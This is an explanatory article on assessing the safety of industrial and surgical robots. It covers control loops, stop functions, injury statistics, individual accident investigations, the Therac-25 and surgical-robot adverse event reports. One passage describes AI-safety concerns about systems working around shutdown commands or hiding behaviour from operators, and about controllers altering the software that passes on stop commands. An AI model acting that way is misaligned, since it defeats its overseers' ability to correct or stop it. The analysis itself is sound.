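# How engineers assess the dangers of AI-controlled robots in factories and hospitals

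## How a robot is controlled and what engineers mean by safe

Industrial robots are programmable machines that lift, weld, paint, sort and carry things in factories and warehouses. Related machines hold instruments in operating rooms. Most of these machines follow instructions that a person wrote or recorded. Some newer ones are partly controlled by software that engineers trained on examples instead of writing its rules themselves.

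Engineers have established methods for judging whether a machine will hurt someone, including injury records, accident investigations, a search for hazards before the machine goes into use, mathematical proof, trials, and safety standards. They developed these methods for machines whose behaviour somebody had specified in advance, so it matters how far the methods apply to machines whose behaviour is partly learned from data. In a separate, mostly academic literature, researchers argue that advanced AI may resist people's attempts to correct it. Engineers and these researchers often mean different things by "control".

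### The feedback loop in a robot arm

A robot arm with six joints might pick metal parts out of a bin and load them into a machine tool. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a guide for inspectors from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), lists four main parts of such a system: the arm, a control system, a handheld programming unit called a teach pendant, and a tool at the end of the arm, which in this example is a gripper.

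Each joint has a motor and a sensor that measures the joint's angle. Suppose the shoulder joint should be at 30 degrees and the sensor reads 28. The controller calculates the error, 2 degrees, and sends the motor a command that grows with the error. In its simplest form the rule is u = K × (target angle − measured angle), where u is the command and K is a number that an engineer tunes. When the motor has moved the joint to 29 degrees, the error has halved and the next command is smaller. Real controllers add terms for speed and load, and they repeat the cycle hundreds of times a second or more. Because each command depends on a new measurement, the arm can correct for unexpected friction or knocks.

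On a conventional robot, the target angles come from the task program, which a worker typically creates by using the teach pendant to move the arm through a series of positions and store them. OSHA points out that the resulting motion is predictable as long as the workpiece and the surroundings stay the same. However, a complex program may contain movements so rare that they surprise the people nearby.

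The arrangement of parts in a jumbled bin keeps changing, so this arm also needs a camera and a way to decide where to reach. That adds a second, slower loop around the first. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe the wider cycle, in which sensors produce observations, models use them to select an action, controllers turn the action into motor commands, and new observations show what the action did. The scene can change while this slower loop runs, so a grasp point that was right when the camera took its picture may be wrong when the gripper arrives.

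### Where learning can enter

Learning can enter the arm's software at several stages. In perception, a trained model finds the parts in the camera image, though it may outline a part correctly without determining its weight or friction. In planning, a language model can choose which of the robot's existing skills to use next, such as clearing an obstruction before reaching for a part. In movement, a trained model produces the motion itself. Vision-language-action models, for example, turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot actions. For safety purposes, a "learned controller" is the part of the software that chooses movements by rules fitted to data.

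One trained model can do several of these jobs at once, or engineers can divide them between learned and hand-written parts. This makes the cause of a failure hard to find. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been poor, or the movement may have come too late. The missed grasp looks the same in each case, so engineers can distinguish these causes only by using records from the separate components.

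The fourth place for AI is the safety function, which is supposed to protect people when the rest of the system goes wrong. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) describes one attempt to put it there, using AI to help recognise people, unexpected objects and risky human movements around a robot. The paper acknowledges the difficulty that AI gives probabilities, while safety circuits have to be deterministic. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) goes further and trains the stop itself. After a stop command, one learned policy brings a humanoid robot to rest, while separate learned estimators judge whether stopping is still feasible.

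Controllers also differ in when they learn. Engineers can train a controller once, test it and then freeze it, so that its parameters (the numbers fitted during training) no longer change. A frozen controller still reacts to what it senses. If a part lies in a new position, the arm reaches somewhere new, but the rule that connects image to movement stays the same. A controller that keeps learning while in use changes that rule.

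In a common arrangement between these, robots record their experience, engineers use the records to train new parameters elsewhere, and the robots receive the update later. Gao and colleagues hold that the new parameters need validation before release. They also note that a robot can store records or skills in a memory and draw on them later without any change to its parameters. Such a robot counts as frozen by the usual test, but its behavior may still change over time.

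Whether a controller is frozen or keeps learning greatly affects how far engineers can rely on its test results. Test results for a frozen controller still describe the controller in use, although they may become less useful if conditions drift away from those in training, which engineers call distribution shift. A controller that keeps learning may have changed since it was tested. Official descriptions do not always distinguish the two. OSHA writes that AI lets robot systems "adjust or change programming functions based on sensory input changes", which could describe either.

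### Hazard, risk and stopping

Machine builders call a machine safe when its designers have reduced the risk adequately, though some risk always remains. *Safety of machinery* (2010), the International Organization for Standardization's basic standard for designers, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines how severe the harm would be with how probable it is.

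The moving arm is a hazard even when it works perfectly. The risk is low when nobody can reach the arm and becomes high when a worker leans into the bin while it moves. Designers assume that any hazard will eventually hurt someone unless they address it. ISO says they should first design the hazard out, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on warnings and instructions.

Risk therefore depends more on the whole installation than on the robot. In the part of its industrial robot standard on finished installations, ISO (2025) contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large but harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. The standard has dropped the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can validate only a particular application, not the arm on its own, as fit for people to share.

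A safety function is a function whose failure can immediately increase the risk. For example, a light curtain, which is a row of light beams, may guard the open side of a robot arm's work area. When a worker breaks a beam, the arm must stop. Detecting the worker, deciding to stop and cutting the motion together make up one safety function. The function is meant to bring the machine to a safe state. For robots, the OPC Foundation, an industry body for data exchange standards, describes this as a defined state free of hazards. For most machines, that means standing still with the power off. Designers must still account for gravity, because an arm without working brakes can drop and a humanoid that loses power can fall over.

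A light curtain triggers a protective stop, which halts the robot automatically and keeps its place in the program so that work can resume easily. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing the red button. *Industrial robots* (2015), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers (DGUV), requires separate inputs for the two stops on every industrial robot, and releasing the emergency button must not by itself restart the machine.

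Stops also differ in whether and when they cut power to the motors. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately. A category 1 stop brakes the robot under control and then cuts power, while a category 2 stop halts the robot and holds it in position with the power on. Universal Robots, a manufacturer of robot arms, uses category 1 for its emergency stop and category 2 for its protective stop. If the motors stay powered, DGUV requires safe monitoring of the standstill.

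DGUV divides the time a robot takes to stop into reaction time, which is almost constant, and braking time, which depends on the load, the speed and how far the arm is stretched out. If an arm takes half a second to stop, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 0.8 metres in that time. A light curtain closer to the arm than that would detect the person too late to protect them. Engineers therefore measure stopping times on the installed robot rather than relying on the manufacturer's figures alone.

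ISO defines a failure as the moment when an item loses its ability to perform a required function, a definition that fits learned software badly. A note to the definition says the concept does not apply to items consisting only of software. A trained model that sends the arm to the wrong place has not worn out the way a motor can; its parameters produced that movement. Machine safety engineers treat software mistakes as design errors and control how people write and check the program. But this approach requires a specification to check the program against, and a learned controller often has none that is detailed enough.

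### Why the safety function stands apart

Engineers traditionally rely on the task controller as little as possible for safety. DGUV states that the program a robot uses for production normally does not meet safety requirements, so an independent protection system with two channels must be placed above it. In a typical design, two processors each handle the safety signals, compare data with each other and control the switch that cuts power to the motors. A single fault should not disable the protection. Engineers grade the reliability of such a safety function with a performance level from a to e.

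Engineers have good practical reasons to keep a robot's stop function separate from its task controller. Production programs are long, and people change them often. A stop function is small, changes rarely, and has few enough states that engineers can test it thoroughly. If it works whatever the task controller commands, the safety case for stopping does not depend on understanding the task controller. This is a considerable advantage when the task controller is a neural network, and it explains why *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) keeps the separation. Its readiness criteria include independent safety mechanisms, safety checks that run separately from the robot's actions, and overrides that only authorised operators can use.

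Separating the safety functions from the machine's control system has limits. Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the standard for safety-related control systems, the safety-related parts can be separate from that system or part of it, and they can also perform ordinary operating tasks. A stop protects only against dangers that stopping removes, so it does little for a worker who is already pinned or a patient with an instrument inside the body. If the safety function itself contains a learned model, the argument for separation weakens, because engineers again have to show that the model behaves well in situations they did not test.

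### Three meanings of "uncontrollable"

Control theory has the oldest and narrowest meaning of control. A system is controllable if some input can bring it from any starting state to any desired state in finite time. A system that obeys dx/dt = Ax + Bu is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. Here x is the state, which has n components, u is the input, and the matrices A and B describe the machine. For example, if a machine has two joints that do not affect each other and a motor on the first only, then n is 2, A is zero and B is (1, 0), so the matrix has rank 1. The system is uncontrollable because no command can move the second joint.

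A robot that is not fully controllable need not be dangerous, since a joint that cannot move may be harmless. A perfectly controllable arm can still break someone's ribs. Controllability depends on the robot's body and motors, so replacing a hand-written controller with a learned one does not change it. Engineers determine whether a robot is controllable by analyzing the equations that describe it and testing whether those equations match the real machine.

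In machine safety, an uncontrollable robot is one that people cannot stop reliably. The evidence comes from measured stopping times, component failure rates, hazard analyses, and investigations of accidents in which a stop was missing, late or bypassed. Universal Robots calls a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, an "uncontrolled stop". The term can mislead, because the stop is a protective measure and does not mean that the robot is out of control.

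When AI safety researchers call a system unsafe, they usually mean that it acts against correction, for instance by working around a shutdown command or hiding behaviour that its operators would change. They use "loss of control" for cases where nobody can govern the system's actions and there is no clear way to regain control. Evidence that a system acts against correction has to come from observing how it responds to correction, from experiments on how training produces such behaviour, and from theoretical argument. An injury report alone is not enough, because an investigator would need logs showing that a correction reached the system and that the system's own choices then defeated it.

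The related idea of "meaningful human control" grew out of debates on autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, say it requires that people can understand a system's decisions, intervene in them and remain accountable. A machine can fail to meet this standard without resisting anyone, if it is too fast or too opaque for its supervisor.

Writers easily move from one sense of "control" to another. In Control Global's *Can we control robots?* (2019), the control consultant Béla Lipták warns that nothing is more dangerous than "an out-of-control control loop", and within the same paragraph moves from human overrides in cars to humanity's control over AI development. Overrides in cars depend on switches and brakes. Evidence about such hardware bears on resistance to correction in one respect. A controller that cannot influence the power switch cannot prevent a stop, however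 it was trained, but this guarantee is lost if the stop command passes through software that the controller can alter.

### From the surgeon's hand to the robot's own choice

Robots vary widely in how much they decide for themselves. At one end are teleoperated surgical robots. The surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of handles, and a computer makes the instruments inside the patient copy the motion, usually scaled down and with the tremor filtered out. The surgeon still chooses the movements. ISO's *Robotics* (2021), the field's standard vocabulary, requires a robot to have some autonomy, meaning it can perform its tasks based on its current state and sensing, without human intervention. A purely teleoperated manipulator is therefore a "robotic device" under this standard, although hospitals, manufacturers and newspapers call it a robot.

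A welding arm that repeats a stored path works without a person guiding it, but it makes almost no decisions. In warehouses, some automatic vehicles follow a fixed guide path, while mobile robots find their own way around obstacles, often using hand-written rules. In the most autonomous systems, a person sets a goal and a learned controller selects the movements.

Autonomy and learning are therefore separate properties. The welding arm is autonomous but uses no learned software. In a teleoperated surgical system, a trained model could label tissue on the surgeon's screen while the surgeon makes every movement. Liu and Xu argue that in high-risk work, including the control of surgical robots, AI should only support a human who makes the final decision. To interpret an injury, however, an investigator has to find out who or what actually chose the movement, and whether learned software had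 any part in it.

In one accident that OSHA describes, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. This caused the sensor to send the signal to resume, and the arm moved and struck the worker. The robot moved on its own, but it was following a stored program, and OSHA lists missing safeguards and a failure to lock out the power as the likely causes.

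## Injury records and accident investigations from factories and warehouses

The accident with the light-beam sensor follows a common pattern. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) counted 41 deaths involving robots, and in at least 24 of them someone was maintaining the robot at the time. Layne did this work at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US federal institute that studies work injuries. Three other studies cover severe injuries, compensation claims and accidents in South Korea. Engineers can use these records to find out who gets hurt and during what kind of work, but not how dangerous a robot is per hour of use or whether its control was learned.

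### Deaths in the United States

Layne used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news reports and government files. The census has codes for the kind of machine involved in a death, but during those years it had no separate code for robots. A surgical robot, for example, shared a code with many other kinds of medical equipment. So Layne searched the short written descriptions of the accidents for words such as "robot", "autonomous" and "laser guided", and read the matches to confirm that a robot was involved.

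Stationary robots accounted for 34 of the 41 deaths (83%) and mobile robots for seven. In 32 cases (78%), the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power. This includes any movement driven by the robot's motors, such as repeating a stored path or moving after a colleague restarted it, so it does not imply that the robot chose the movement. The type of work was described for 17 of the maintenance deaths, and in 12 of those the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Most of the cases appeared to involve traditional industrial robots.

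Layne believes the true number of deaths is higher, partly because the search left out terms such as "manipulator". The shares are also minimums, since a description may omit what the worker was doing. Maintenance appears in 42% of the cases from 1992 to 2004 and in 73% of those from 2005 to 2017. The later descriptions are longer and more detailed, however, so maintenance may have been just as common in the earlier deaths.

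NIOSH (2017) had earlier announced that its researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015, 20 more than Layne found in a period two years longer. In a later slide presentation, NIOSH called the 61 an estimate from unpublished keyword analyses of the same census. Layne does not discuss the difference. The most likely explanation is that he reviewed each case and rejected accidents whose descriptions mentioned a robot only because it was part of the dead worker's usual job.

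OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" list 20 accidents between January 2019 and February 2024. Nine were fatal, including one titled "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes", so the results may include deaths that robots didn't cause. A narrower definition of a robot could also have removed some of the 61 cases in the older estimate. That estimate is still cited, and EHS Today's *Robot Safety* (2018) turned it into a minimum by writing "at least 61".

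### Severe injuries and compensation claims

In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) searched OSHA's severe injury reports and found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23, with mobile robots, caused 27 injuries, mostly broken legs and feet. Sanders and colleagues conclude that workplaces need guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot. A sensor that reliably detects a whole person may still miss fingers reaching into a gripper.

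Most robot injuries are much less serious. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examines claims to the state insurer, which covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. A keyword search found 2,399 possible cases, and three reviewers read each one and kept 1,076. In 85% of these claims, the worker needed only medical care or missed no more than seven days of work. Six claims for permanent total disability accounted for about half of the $8.3 million total cost.

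Robot-related claims in this study can include injuries that a robot did not cause. About 58% of the claims involved contact with objects or equipment. Another 21% involved overexertion, such as a back strain from lifting a robot component, and 11% were falls, slips and trips. In at least 202 claims, the robot had no power at the time.

Yearly claims fell by 51% over the two decades, according to a statistical model the researchers fitted to the annual counts. Claims involving at least eight days off work fell by 61%. In manufacturing, the number dropped from 68 in 2001 to 23 in 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards and better technology contributed, which is plausible, but they did not test this. Claims would also fall if fewer people worked in the insured factories, if more employers insured themselves, or if injured workers became less willing to file.

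Suresh and colleagues report that 76% of the claims involved robot arms in collaborative applications, in which people and robots share a workspace. This is the finding most relevant to newer robots, but also the least reliable. Reviewers assigned the label from accident descriptions of one to three sentences. They counted assembly, material handling, quality inspection and welding as examples of collaborative applications, although conventional robots have done all of these jobs for decades. They put only 3% of claims in the main alternative category, "autonomous or automatic". A claim from a worker who loads parts into an ordinary welding cell could easily end up in the collaborative group.

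The study's reviewers coded 815 claims as collaborative, but they could confirm that the robot had no cage in only 336 claims of any kind. In at least 479 of the collaborative claims, therefore, the robot either had a cage or the description left this unclear. The claims also begin in 2001, while the researchers date the safety standards for collaborative applications to 2012 and 2016. The 76% is best read as the share of claims in which a person was doing some job together with a robot. It does not show that robots designed to work without fences cause three-quarters of injuries.

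Ohio's data provide little information about large automated warehouses, because most very large employers in the state insure themselves and so do not appear. Transportation, warehousing and utilities combined accounted for only four claims. Healthcare and social assistance accounted for 12, all by workers, because harm to patients goes into separate reports on medical devices.

### Accidents and their causes in South Korea

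*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) analyzes 369 accidents between 2009 and 2019, collected from government statistics and investigation reports, to try to explain why robot accidents keep happening. In 52% of them a robot caught or crushed part of the worker's body, and in 36% it collided with the worker. Maintenance accounted for 43% of the accidents and installation or preparation for 11%. The other 46% happened during operation, typically when something unusual was happening, such as a worker removing debris without stopping the robot properly.

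The researchers first classed the direct cause of each accident as either unsafe behaviour or an unsafe condition. They then used a standard checklist method to trace the accident back to root causes in the person, the job or the wider system. They attributed 237 of the 369 accidents to unsafe behaviour, including 148 in which someone had entered or reached into a dangerous place, and the other 132 to unsafe conditions. Among the root causes, they found inadequate physical capability in 335 cases, mental stress in 219 and physical stress in 80. These counts overlap because one accident can have several root causes.

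The descriptions of what happened are more convincing than the proposed root causes. Lee and colleagues write that access to dangerous places "is thought to be caused by" pressures such as haste, heavy workloads and tight deadlines. This may well be right, but they did not compare the injured workers with uninjured workers under the same pressures. They also name 2007 as the year with the fewest accidents, although their data start in 2009.

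Classing an accident as unsafe behaviour can also hide a design problem. A worker who reaches a moving arm did something dangerous, but the installation allowed it. On one smartphone production line that Lee and colleagues examined, people worked less than two metres from a robot without any physical barrier. The company's risk assessment listed 27 hazards and called for immediate measures, such as protective equipment, against 20 of them. Under ISO's principles, the company should first have tried to remove the hazards or guard against them. Lee and colleagues instead recommend that risk assessments also cover stress, workload and communication. The two recommendations are compatible, but a fence still protects workers when they are tired.

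The 35 accidents that the researchers attribute to "maloperation" are the most relevant to faulty control. They use this term for both mistakes by workers and malfunctions of robots, so readers cannot tell from the figures how often a robot did something its program did not call for.

### Why these numbers give no accident rate

To compare the danger of two kinds of robot, engineers need to divide the number of injuries by a measure of exposure, such as robot-hours (the number of robots multiplied by the hours each one runs). Suppose two factories each have two injuries in a year. If the first ran its robots for 20,000 robot-hours and the second for 200,000, the first had one injury per 10,000 robot-hours, ten times the rate of the second.

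None of the four studies has this denominator. Suresh and colleagues could not even calculate claims per worker, because they did not have reliable employee numbers for every employer. If claims in Ohio halved while robot-hours doubled, the rate per robot-hour fell by three-quarters, but if robot-hours also halved, the rate did not change. Lee and colleagues repeat a claim that Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries, but they do not adjust for how many robots each country uses.

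Layne's figures have the same problem. He found 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. This suggests that each robot became less likely to kill someone. Confirming this would require the number of robots in use in the United States and the hours they ran.

Even robot-hours are an imperfect measure, because a fenced robot running in an empty hall endangers nobody. Dividing maintenance deaths by the hours people spend inside the robot's area would give a better measure of risk. Those hours are probably a small part of a robot's working life, so the risk per hour is likely to be much higher during maintenance than during production, although nobody can calculate the difference from these records.

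NIOSH's slide presentation and a later one, *NIOSH Robotics Research in Other Industries* (Carr, 2023), both state that traditional robots have a good safety record. NIOSH's evidence is that 61 robot-related deaths are less than 1% (in fact about 0.03%) of the more than 190,000 fatal work injuries in the same period. But most of those 190,000 people probably never worked near a robot, so the comparison shows that robots account for a small share of workplace deaths nationally and is very little evidence of the risk to someone who repairs them.

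*Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) cites Swedish research that found one accident for every 40 robots in 1977. This early rate is per robot, not per hour, and describes machines from half a century ago.

### No record of learned control

The records also lack any field for the type of controller. Layne noted whether the robot was stationary or mobile, whether it had an arm or a cage, and whether someone was maintaining it. Suresh and colleagues coded mobility, collaboration, caging and power. A reader of either study cannot tell a robot that followed a stored path from one whose movements came from a trained model. The Korean categories do not make this distinction either. Sanders and colleagues had to rely on the written narratives in OSHA's reports, and they call for more structured and detailed reporting.

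BLS introduced a new version of its injury classification with the data for 2023, and Layne reports that the bureau had been considering separate codes for robots. Such codes would make robot accidents easier to find, but they would not identify the software. Suresh and colleagues recommend recording the robot's model number, which would help more, but two robots of the same model can run different controllers, and a robot's parameters can change from one week to the next. To attribute an injury to learned control, investigators would need to know which software version was running, whether it was trained, and what commands it sent in the seconds before the accident.

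These studies therefore don't show whether learned controllers are safe. The latest of the four datasets ends in 2022, so they mostly describe older machines. Neither the absence of injuries listed under learned controllers nor the 41 deaths and 1,076 claims should count as evidence for or against the safety of AI.

### Accidents step by step

Accounts of individual accidents contain more detail about the movement that injured someone and the measures that should have prevented it. In most of them, the robot seems to have followed its program or its operator's commands.

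Robert Williams, 25, died at a Ford factory in Michigan on January 25, 1979, in the first known robot-related death in the United States. Posch (2026) writes in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* that the factory used automated vehicles to fetch parts from a storage rack, but Williams had to fetch them by hand because of a problem with the inventory system. He climbed to the third level of the rack, where the arm of a one-ton vehicle crushed him from behind.

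The robot was still active while Williams was in its path, so at a minimum there was no reliable way to cut its power before anyone climbed in. Posch does not mention a fence or a sensor that should have stopped it. According to Layne, the robot kept working, and nobody found Williams for half an hour. This suggests that it was doing its normal task, although neither account includes an examination of its controls. Williams was there because of the inventory problem, which does not explain why the arm moved as it did.

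Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker at a Japanese plant, died in 1981 while trying to fix a robot arm. Unhooking the plant's safety fence would have cut the robot's power, but Posch reports that Urada jumped over the fence and then accidentally activated the arm in manual mode. His colleagues did not know how to turn the robot off and could not help him.

The details are not certain. Sanderson and colleagues describe an unnamed Japanese repairman who climbed over a safety fence while a robot was operating and died when it pushed him into a grinding machine. This may be the same accident. If so, the two accounts differ on whether the robot was already running when he entered. They agree that he bypassed the barrier, and neither mentions a fault in the controller.

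The best-documented early case happened at a US die-casting company on July 21, 1984. Sanderson and colleagues visited the plant about a month later and interviewed managers, operators and rescuers. The robot took a hot casting out of a machine, dipped it into a tank to cool it, and placed it in a press that trimmed the edges. The 27-step cycle took about a minute. Two horizontal rails protected the work area, with an interlocked gate meant to stop the robot when opened, but two gaps beside the equipment, 81 and 48 centimetres wide, were unguarded.

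A 34-year-old operator with 15 years of experience entered the area while the robot was running. He had an air hose, so his colleagues thought he wanted to clear scrap metal from the floor. He may have climbed over or through the rails or walked through a gap. As the robot turned, its rear end pinned him against a steel post. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest because its programmed movement was incomplete.

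The operator at the next machine heard the air hose hissing steadily for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. Workers tried several times to free the trapped man with the robot's handheld programming unit, but succeeded only after someone brought a unit from another robot. The man died five days later.

The company had installed the post to restrict the arm if it ever moved erratically. In this accident, the robot was following its normal program, which did not include releasing a trapped person, and the post created the narrow space in which the man was caught. Sanderson and colleagues advise against such posts and suggest software that reverses the robot when it meets an obstruction.

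In 2015 a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old worker at a water bottling company in Washington State. According to *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019), the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm when its sensors detected an obstacle. Investigators believe the worker then tried to remove a piece of plastic from the forks. He was probably bending or kneeling beneath them, where the sensors could not detect him. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed work automatically, and the forks came down on him.

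The manufacturer required workers to press the emergency stop before removing an obstacle, but the worker apparently had not done so. The vehicle had only made an automatic protective stop, so it started moving again, as designed, once its path appeared clear. A better object-recognition model might have detected him, but requiring a person to restart the vehicle after every protective stop would have protected him even without object recognition.

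A more recent death involved an employee who knew that the robots were running. On March 29, 2018, a 63-year-old employee entered a robot cell to adjust a sensor, then asked the operator to restart the equipment to check the fix. According to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, which reproduces OSHA's summary, the employee watched the three robots complete two cycles without incident. During the third cycle, the employee entered the area of one of the robots, which moved down, struck the employee's head and pushed it onto a fixture, where a probe pierced the skull.

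The summary does not describe the guards around the cell or explain how the employee got past them. The robots were running automatically with a person within reach, and nothing stopped them in time. The fatal movement was probably part of the usual program, since two normal cycles came before it. Without the controller's records, however, investigators cannot rule out that the sensor adjustment changed something.

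### Maintenance and bypassed guards

Sanderson and colleagues noticed the pattern in 1986, when they compared the die-casting death with four deaths in Japan. All five workers were trained and experienced. They had entered the robot's area to fix a problem and had broken or bypassed a safety measure, knowingly or not. In each case the robot hit the worker from behind and pushed or crushed them against other equipment. The investigators acknowledge that five cases are too few to establish a general rule, but the later US and Korean figures also link accidents to maintenance and to workers dealing with disruptions.

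Guards keep people and robots apart during normal production, but someone clearing a jam or adjusting a sensor must go where the robot is. Their safety then depends on people following a procedure, often under time pressure. The most important procedure is lockout, in which workers shut off every source of energy and lock the switch so that nobody can turn the machine back on. Layne reviews several investigated deaths and notes that in all of them the robot still had power or had not been properly locked out.

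Investigators disagree about how much to blame the workers. Sanderson and colleagues wrote that the victim's behaviour may have been the main factor in the 1984 death, since the robot manufacturer's course had taught him only weeks earlier not to enter the robot's area while it was running. But his coworkers had seen him do it before, and the rails had gaps wide enough to walk through. After his death, the company replaced the rails with a fence that closed the gaps. The fence was probably more dependable than another warning, although Kenji Urada's death shows that people can climb over fences.

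Lockout has to cover other machinery as well as the robot. EHS Today describes a 2016 accident at Nissan in which a contract employee finished replacing a robot's motor and restarted a conveyor. On the floor above, a technician inspecting the conveyor had just put a hand on it and lost three fingers. A judge upheld a $12,675 penalty because the company had not trained its technicians well enough in lockout.

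Employers sometimes prefer to rely on the control system to hold a robot still, to avoid shutting everything down. According to lawyers cited by EHS Today, OSHA has been reluctant to treat programmable controllers as equal to guards or lockout, because software errors and electrical interference can make the controllers fail. This objection predates learned control but applies to it at least as strongly. Lockout and independent stop functions do not depend on how the robot chooses its movements.

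The type of controller matters when a robot must stay powered on, as when someone tests a repair. The employee who died in 2018 had watched two complete cycles, which is a reasonable way to predict the third if the robot runs a stored program. Two uneventful cycles would be much weaker evidence with a learned controller, because the robot's next movement may change when a person steps into the camera's view.

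## Reports of harm from surgical robots and AI-guided surgery

The Therac-25, a radiation machine, is medicine's standard example of what can happen when software replaces an independent safeguard. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six cancer patients in the United States and Canada. At least three of them died of their injuries.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons or with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into place. Without the target, the strong beam would hit the patient directly. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that blocked the beam when the turntable was in the wrong position, whatever the software commanded. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the turntable's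 position.

Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the Therac-25 accidents in a 1993 investigation. At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to electrons. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and did not register a correction made during that time, so the beam fired at X-ray strength with no target in its path. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54", and the operator, who was used to harmless error messages, pressed the key to continue. The older Therac-20 had the same programming error, but there it only blew fuses because hardware interlocks cut off the beam.

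A different error caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington. A counter in the program returned to zero on every 256th pass, and at zero the program skipped a check of the turntable's position.

No part had broken in either case. AECL's safety analysis had excluded programming errors, and after an earlier overdose in Ontario the company blamed a switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. Engineers still cite the Therac-25 as a reason to keep protection independent of the main software, even when people have written all of that software by hand.

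Hospitals were also slow to learn that other hospitals had the same problems. US rules at the time required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report such accidents to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Congress extended the requirement to hospitals in 1990.

### How the FDA collects reports

The FDA publishes reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Manufacturers, importers and the facilities that use devices must report, while doctors, nurses and patients may report voluntarily. According to *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, a report describes an incident in which a device may have caused or contributed to a death or injury, or a malfunction that could do so if it happened again.

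A report is therefore evidence that someone thought the device might be involved, but it does not establish that the device caused the harm. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, describes 16 reports that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and outsiders cannot check it because Medtronic declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case.

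Duplicate reports can also inflate the totals. If a hospital, a surgeon and a manufacturer each report the same stroke, a simple count includes it three times. Other incidents never reach the database, because nobody recognised the device's role or nobody filed a report.

Like the factory records, MAUDE lacks the denominator needed to calculate a rate. Researchers have to get the number of operations elsewhere, usually from the manufacturer.

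### Surgical robots from 2000 to 2013

Leveson later helped to analyse 14 years of these reports for *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016). The researchers searched 2.9 million MAUDE records for the names of surgical robots and their manufacturers. They then used a program to pick out injuries, malfunctions and types of operation from the written descriptions, and reviewed its output by hand. They found 10,624 reports, of which 8,061 were classed as malfunctions, 1,391 as injuries and 144 as deaths, while 1,028 had another event type or none. Manufacturers and distributors had filed about 98% of all the reports found.

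US surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in the same period. That makes one report for every 164 operations and one reported death for every 12,000.

The main machine in these reports was the da Vinci, a teleoperated robot made by Intuitive Surgical. In *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*, Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied the hazard analysis method STPA to a similar research robot, whose brakes engage when the surgeon lifts a foot from a pedal. A fault in the software that passes on the surgeon's movements can send an instrument to the wrong place, but the software does not decide where to cut. The 10,624 reports are therefore evidence about complex machinery under a surgeon's control and provide almost none about learned controllers.

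The table shows the technical problems that Alemzadeh and colleagues identified. One report can appear in several rows.

| Problem | Reports | Filed as injury | Filed as death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 |
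| Video and imaging problems | 275 | 18 | 0 |
| Other, such as damaged cables | 5,092 | 55 | 1 |

"Unintended operation" is the category closest to a robot acting on its own. It includes movements that the surgeon did not command or could not stop, but also instruments that the system did not recognise, that did not work, or that stayed open or closed. The category's 1,078 reports are therefore an upper limit on the reported cases of uncommanded movement, and the actual number of such reports could be much smaller.

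System errors show why a safe state is harder to define in an operating room than in a factory. The robot's safety mechanisms raise these errors when they detect a problem the robot cannot recover from by itself. The surgical team must then restart the robot or finish without it while the patient is under anaesthetic. System errors and video problems appeared in 7% of the reports but accounted for 82% of the restarts and 59% of the cases in which surgeons switched to another technique.

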